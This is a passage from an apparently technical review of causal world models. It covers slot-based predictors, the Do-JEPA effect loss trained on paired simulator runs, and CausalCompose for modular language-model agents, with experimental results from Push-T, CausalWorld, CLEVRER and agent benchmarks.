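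Replacing patches with slots while keeping DINO-WM's predictor and objective lowered success by 31 percentage points. Changing the predictor and training objective then recovered 28 of those points. The last three models use the same slots, so the slots must have contained most of the information that planning needed, and the difficulty was in training a predictor to use it.

### Running the same state twice

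Hiding an object changes what the model receives, but the training video still records only what actually happened. Resani and Shi change what happens. They save the complete state of a simulator and start two runs from it. The first applies an action $a$, and the second applies a reference action $a_\varnothing$, which usually means doing nothing. Both runs share the same starting state, scenery and random noise, so any difference between them comes from the action. If $z^a$ and $z^{a_\varnothing}$ are the latent states that follow, the true and predicted effects are

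$$\Delta z = z^{a} - z^{a_\varnothing}, \qquad \widehat{\Delta z} = \hat z^{a} - \hat z^{a_\varnothing}$$

Their method, Do-JEPA, adds an effect loss to the usual prediction loss. Over $N$ pairs of runs, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big\lVert \widehat{\Delta z}_n - \Delta z_n \big\rVert^2$$

In the earlier example, a hard push moves block B to position 6 and a soft push moves it to 4. One model predicts 7 and 5, and another predicts 5 for both. The true effect of pushing hard instead of softly is 2. The first model also predicts a difference of 2, so its effect loss is zero, while the second predicts no difference and has a loss of 4.

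If the errors in the two runs are $e_a$ and $e_\varnothing$, an ordinary loss is $e_a^2 + e_\varnothing^2$, whereas the effect loss is $(e_a - e_\varnothing)^2$. The effect loss therefore penalises only the difference between the two errors, and any error the predictions share cancels out.

The paired runs also add training data, which could help on its own. Resani and Shi therefore use an information-matched control that trains on both runs as ordinary examples, without a loss that compares them.

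### Finding the object that an action affects

In one synthetic test, four objects form a ring and each passes some of its motion to the next. Three more slots hold irrelevant variables. Each action is a push at some contact point and doesn't specify which object is hit. In training, a hidden factor gives the irrelevant variables a correlation of 0.95 with the action. The test data reverse this correlation.

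The model has to select which slot receives the action. A common approach is to make it select as few slots as possible, in the hope that these will be the right ones. With such a sparse mask, the model put nearly all the weight on a single slot, and that slot was irrelevant in every test case. Adding the effect loss did not help. The model can pass a push from slot to slot, so the action can enter at a wrong slot and still have its effect where the loss requires it.

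Resani and Shi then used the paired runs to label where each action enters. The label for slot $i$ is its share of the immediate effect:

$$y_i = \frac{\lVert \Delta z^i \rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert \Delta z^j \rVert^2}$$

If a push immediately changes only object 2, $y_2$ is 1 and the other labels are 0. With these labels, the mask selected the right object in 1,999 of the 2,000 test cases (99.95%). The errors in this table are in thousandths.

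| Model | Right slot chosen | Prediction error | Effect error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden slots and effect loss, no mask | Does not choose | 2.67 | 0.35 |
| Sparse mask | 0% | 8.70 | 11 |
| Sparse mask and effect loss | 0% | 8.55 | 10 |
| Sparse mask, effect loss and labels | 99.95% | 3.43 | 0.93 |

Prediction error was a poor indicator of whether a model had found the right object. Of the four models, the one with the lowest error of both kinds has no mask, so no part of it represents where the action enters.

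Resani and Shi point out that the comparison is flawed because the model with labels also used a lower mask temperature, which makes the choice of slot sharper, and they did not test that change separately. Sparsity did not fail in an easier version with three objects and one irrelevant variable, where the sparse mask gave the irrelevant slot only about 3% of its weight.

### When observations are too infrequent

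Do-JEPA can also learn which objects affect which others by recording when each one starts to respond to a push. If A responds one step before B, the method labels A as a possible cause of B's response. On the ring of four objects, models trained with these labels recovered exactly the four true links in all three training runs.

The method needs observations frequent enough to separate the responses. If the finger pushes A and A pushes B between two camera frames, the images are the same as if the finger had pushed both blocks directly. Resani and Shi measured this problem with a ring of six objects, where an effect travels through four stages after the push. The F1 score in the table accounts for both missed and false links, and a score of 1 is perfect.

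| Largest number of stages between observations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for direct links | 0.999 | 0.549 | 0.502 | 0.337 |
| F1 for direct or indirect influence | 0.999 | 0.935 | 0.992 | 0.894 |
| Prediction error | 0.0105 | 0.0103 | 0.0105 | 0.0104 |

With infrequent observations, the models could still learn which objects influence which others within the interval between observations, but not by what route. Prediction error stayed almost the same throughout. The route matters for interventions because gluing object A to the table would protect object B from a finger's push if the push reaches B through A, but not if the finger pushes B directly.

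### Effects predicted from images

The synthetic tests supply one slot per variable, but camera images are not divided this way. To test the effect loss on images, Resani and Shi used models like LeWorldModel, which have an undivided latent state.

Resani and Shi first fine-tuned the released LeWorldModel on 10,000 pairs of runs from Push-T. Its error in predicting effects was 28.4% lower than the control's, and its ordinary prediction error was 39.7% lower. Both errors are distances between latent states, though, and each model has its own scale. When they converted the predicted effects to movements of the block, the error was only 7% lower than the control's for pairs in which the block moved, and about 3% higher on randomly drawn actions.

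These training pairs came from pushes chosen so that half of them would move the block. When trained instead on natural sequences of expert actions, the model predicted the block's movement with 13.5% less error than the control on other natural sequences, and 5% to 6% less on the randomly drawn actions. The benefit therefore depended on which interventions the training data contained.

The other environment was CausalWorld, where a simulated three-fingered robot pushes a block and researchers can change properties such as mass and friction. Resani and Shi built three versions of a benchmark from it. In training, a visual pattern was correlated with whether the action would move the block. The tests reversed that correlation, made the block heavier and changed the friction, or made all of these changes. The table compares models trained with the effect loss to their controls.

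| Difference from the control | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned from the control |
|---|---|---|
| Effect error, familiar conditions | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Effect error, changed physics | 20% lower | 13% lower |
| Ordinary prediction error | 51–53% higher | From 4% lower to 2% higher |

Training from scratch with the effect loss made the models better at predicting what an action changes but worse at predicting what happens overall. In familiar conditions, the error in the block's position rose from about 15 to 23 millimetres. Fine-tuning an already trained model avoided this added error and kept most of the benefit. Reducing the weight of the effect loss to a quarter raised prediction error by about 10% and kept roughly two thirds of the gain under changed physics.

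The tests with changed physics also removed or reversed the visual pattern, so the gain cannot be attributed to the new physics alone. When only the pattern was reversed, the effect error of the models trained from scratch fell by just 3.9%. The benchmark also has only one block, so it cannot test whether a model assigns an effect to the right object.

Better predictions of effects did not improve planning. Fine-tuning all of LeWorldModel on the paired runs lowered its success on Push-T from 94% to 54% with the effect loss and to 58% without it. Resani and Shi then froze the model and trained a small correction that is always zero when the action is to do nothing. This preserved planning, with 87.7% success over 600 episodes compared with 87.8% for the original model.

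Do-JEPA also needs a simulator that can restore its state exactly. Two trials with a real robot never start from quite the same state or share the same noise, so the difference between them includes more than the effect of the action.

### Treating an agent's tools as modules

The same problem arises for software agents. A shopping agent built on a language model might use separate services for orders, payments and shipping. Its log may show that payment comes before shipment, but not whether payment authorises the shipment or a hidden event triggers both. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2026) treat each service as a module with its own state and actions, and use the agent's actions as interventions to find the links between modules. They call their framework CausalCompose (FedCausalCompose in the paper's first version).

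They begin with a bound on the error of models that learn only from logs. Let $Z$ be everything the model receives, including the action, and let $X$ be the outcome in another module. Write $\mu_{\text{obs}}(Z)$ for the average outcome in the logs and $\mu_{\text{int}}(Z)$ for the average when someone sets the action from outside. A model that minimises squared error on the logs learns $\mu_{\text{obs}}$. Its expected squared error under intervention is then

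$$R_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(X - \mu_{\text{int}}(Z))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_{\text{int}}(Z) - \mu_{\text{obs}}(Z))^2\big]$$

where both averages are over cases with the intervention. The error can never be smaller than the second term, however long the logs are.

In the hidden slope example, a pushed block moves with probability 0.86 in the operator's log, but with probability 0.70 if the robot pushes on every trial. The second term is the squared difference between these probabilities, $0.16^2 \approx 0.026$, which adds to the 0.21 that comes from the randomness of the outcome. The bound applies to any model that learns the averages in the log, however many modules it has, so it is a reason to use interventional data or causal assumptions.

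Song and Cai also work out a linear case, in which a hidden cause affects the outcome with strength $\gamma$ and its average shifts by $\mu$ between the logs and the intervention. With a single variable, the extra error is $\gamma^2\mu^2$, so a strength of 2 and a shift of 1.5 add 9 to the error. This case describes a distribution shift that accompanies the intervention, and it differs slightly from confounding as defined earlier, because $do(X = x)$ itself does not change the distribution of hidden causes.

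Their condition for recovering links counts trials. Suppose each trial has a probability of at least $q$ of including an intervention on one module, and at least $r$ of then recording the other module's response. The method finds a link once both have happened. The probability of missing a given link after $N$ trials is at most $(1-qr)^N$, which is less than $e^{-Nqr}$. With $|E|$ links in total,

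$$P(\text{missing any link}) \le |E|\,e^{-Nqr}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \ge \frac{\log(|E|/\alpha)}{qr}$$

trials are enough to keep the risk below $\alpha$. For 14 links and a risk of 5%, that means 12 trials when $qr$ is 0.48 and 42 when it is 0.135.

The condition covers only missed links, and a procedure could avoid missing any by linking every pair of modules. Song and Cai state that recovering the exact graph also requires controlling false links and knowing the delays between modules. They prove that if the method has found every true link and the errors of the individual modules are small enough, the combined causal model predicts interventions better than the log-based one. Errors grow or shrink as they pass between modules, depending on the strength of the links.

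In a synthetic system, recovery of the links did depend on interventions. The F1 score was 0 without any, 0.19 when 10% of the steps included one, and 0.71 at 25%. With more frequent interventions, it rose only to 0.785. When the hidden cause became active, the squared error of a causal model that left it out grew from 0.04 to 24.6.

### Results with language-model agents

In the experiments with real agents in the paper's first version, Song and Cai compared a prompt that included the links between modules with one that described only the usual sequence of events. They did not train a modular world model for the agents, so this was a narrower test.

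The clearest positive result came from APIBank, where an agent completes tasks by calling software tools. The success rate rose from 3.61% with the sequence to 4.64% with the recovered links and 5.67% with the true ones. The 582 runs were divided equally among the three conditions, so these rates correspond to 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 194, and a difference of four could easily be chance.

In customer-service dialogues from the retail part of the benchmark τ-bench, adding links to the prompt lowered agents' success rate by 25 percentage points in one check and 10 in another. When the prompt also included a short instruction to stay focused on the customer's main goal, agents with links did better than agents without them. In the text-based household tasks of ALFWorld, Song and Cai varied the fraction of listed links that were correct. As this fraction rose from none to all, the success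 rates were 30%, 45%, 20%, 35% and 40%, with no clear trend.

Song and Cai conclude that causal information helps when an agent can use it while choosing an action, which is easier when tools have explicit preconditions. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because most of these results come from a single run, and some have margins of error as wide as 21 percentage points. The experiments also do not test whether a model with separate mechanisms predicts interventions better than a monolithic one.

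### Separation, interventional data and the training objective

The most informative evidence about data comes from Resani and Shi, who trained and compared three models on Causal-JEPA's own slots for Push-T. They reversed a visual pattern for the test, so a model that relied on the pattern would fail. They measured errors in pixels.

| Training method | Error in the block's position | Error in the action's effect |
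|---|---|---|
| Hiding slots, as in Causal-JEPA | 39.0 | 20.3 |
| All the paired data as ordinary examples | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Do-JEPA, with its additional losses | 27.2 | 17.9 |

Do-JEPA beat the version that hides slots, but the control with the same data beat Do-JEPA on both measures. Do-JEPA was better mainly at judging whether an action would move the block. So for these slot models, the extra data mattered more than the losses that compared the runs.

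Much of that benefit came from copies of each scene with a different pattern on the border of the image, which the control received in addition to the paired runs. In a preliminary comparison with each method trained once, a slot model without either kind of data had a position error of 36.7 pixels. Adding the second run of each pair lowered this to 33.2, and adding the copies lowered it to 24.3. The copies taught the model to ignore the irrelevant pattern, which helped more than additional examples of actions.

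The training objective matters too. Hiding objects raised scores for models with slots, and the effect loss reduced effect errors for models with one undivided state. An engineer can therefore improve a world model's predictions about actions without first dividing the model into parts.

Evidence about separation itself is scarcer and mixed. Replacing DINO-WM's patches with slots made planning much worse until other changes compensated. But on CLEVRER, OCVP-Seq, which handles each object's own motion separately from its interactions, answered 56.06% of counterfactual questions correctly, compared with 47.29% for SlotFormer, which uses one Transformer for both. Causal-JEPA, which doesn't separate them either, reached 60.19%. All three used the same slot encoder.

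A version of Push-T in which the model receives positions instead of images gives stronger evidence for separation. Resani and Shi compared a model in which the action could directly affect every variable with one in which it directly affected only the agent and could reach other variables only through learned gates. Both models were trained with the effect loss and a penalty for predicting effects on variables that should not respond. The gated model's average predicted effect on those variables was about 2,000 times smaller, and its squared error for the agent's position was 0.95, compared with 3.16 for the other model. Total prediction error differed by about 2%.

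Separation seems to have helped here by limiting predicted effects to the right variables, which matters for predicting what else an intervention will change. But the researchers supplied the variables and specified that actions enter through the agent. In the ring experiment, the model had to learn this, and it needed labels from interventions to do so.

### The comparison with matched computation

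Kim's proposed test would give monolithic and structured models the same data and computation, and would include video generators. Researchers would test the models on altered actions, interventions on objects, changes to hidden variables and delayed effects. The scores would measure whether each model predicts the right outcome, whether it locates the intervention correctly, and how well it handles interventions held out of training. If the monolithic models scored as well as the structured ones, that would count against explicit structure.

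None of the three studies ran this comparison. On CLEVRER, Nam and colleagues left out models without slots because ALOE requires slots. On Push-T they included one, but they measured planning on the usual task, and the two models used very different amounts of computation. Resani and Shi matched the data and tested unfamiliar physics, but did not compare a slot model with an undivided one on images. VCD's earlier comparison with a monolithic model came closer in one respect, because it involved an intervention absent from the original training, but both models then received trajectories from the changed environment.

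Comparing the two models at equal computation could favour either model. DINO-WM took more than eight times as long to plan as Causal-JEPA, so a slot-based planner could try several times as many action sequences in the same time. But Causal-JEPA depends on a slot encoder that has to be trained first, and a fair comparison would include the computation used for that training.

The paired runs from Do-JEPA would suit such a test. Researchers could train a slot model and an undivided model on the same pairs from a scene with several blocks, leaving out every push on one block. They could then compare each block's predicted and true movement when the robot pushes that block. Measuring movement in physical units would avoid comparing different latent states, and scoring each block separately would show whether a model had predicted movement in the wrong one.
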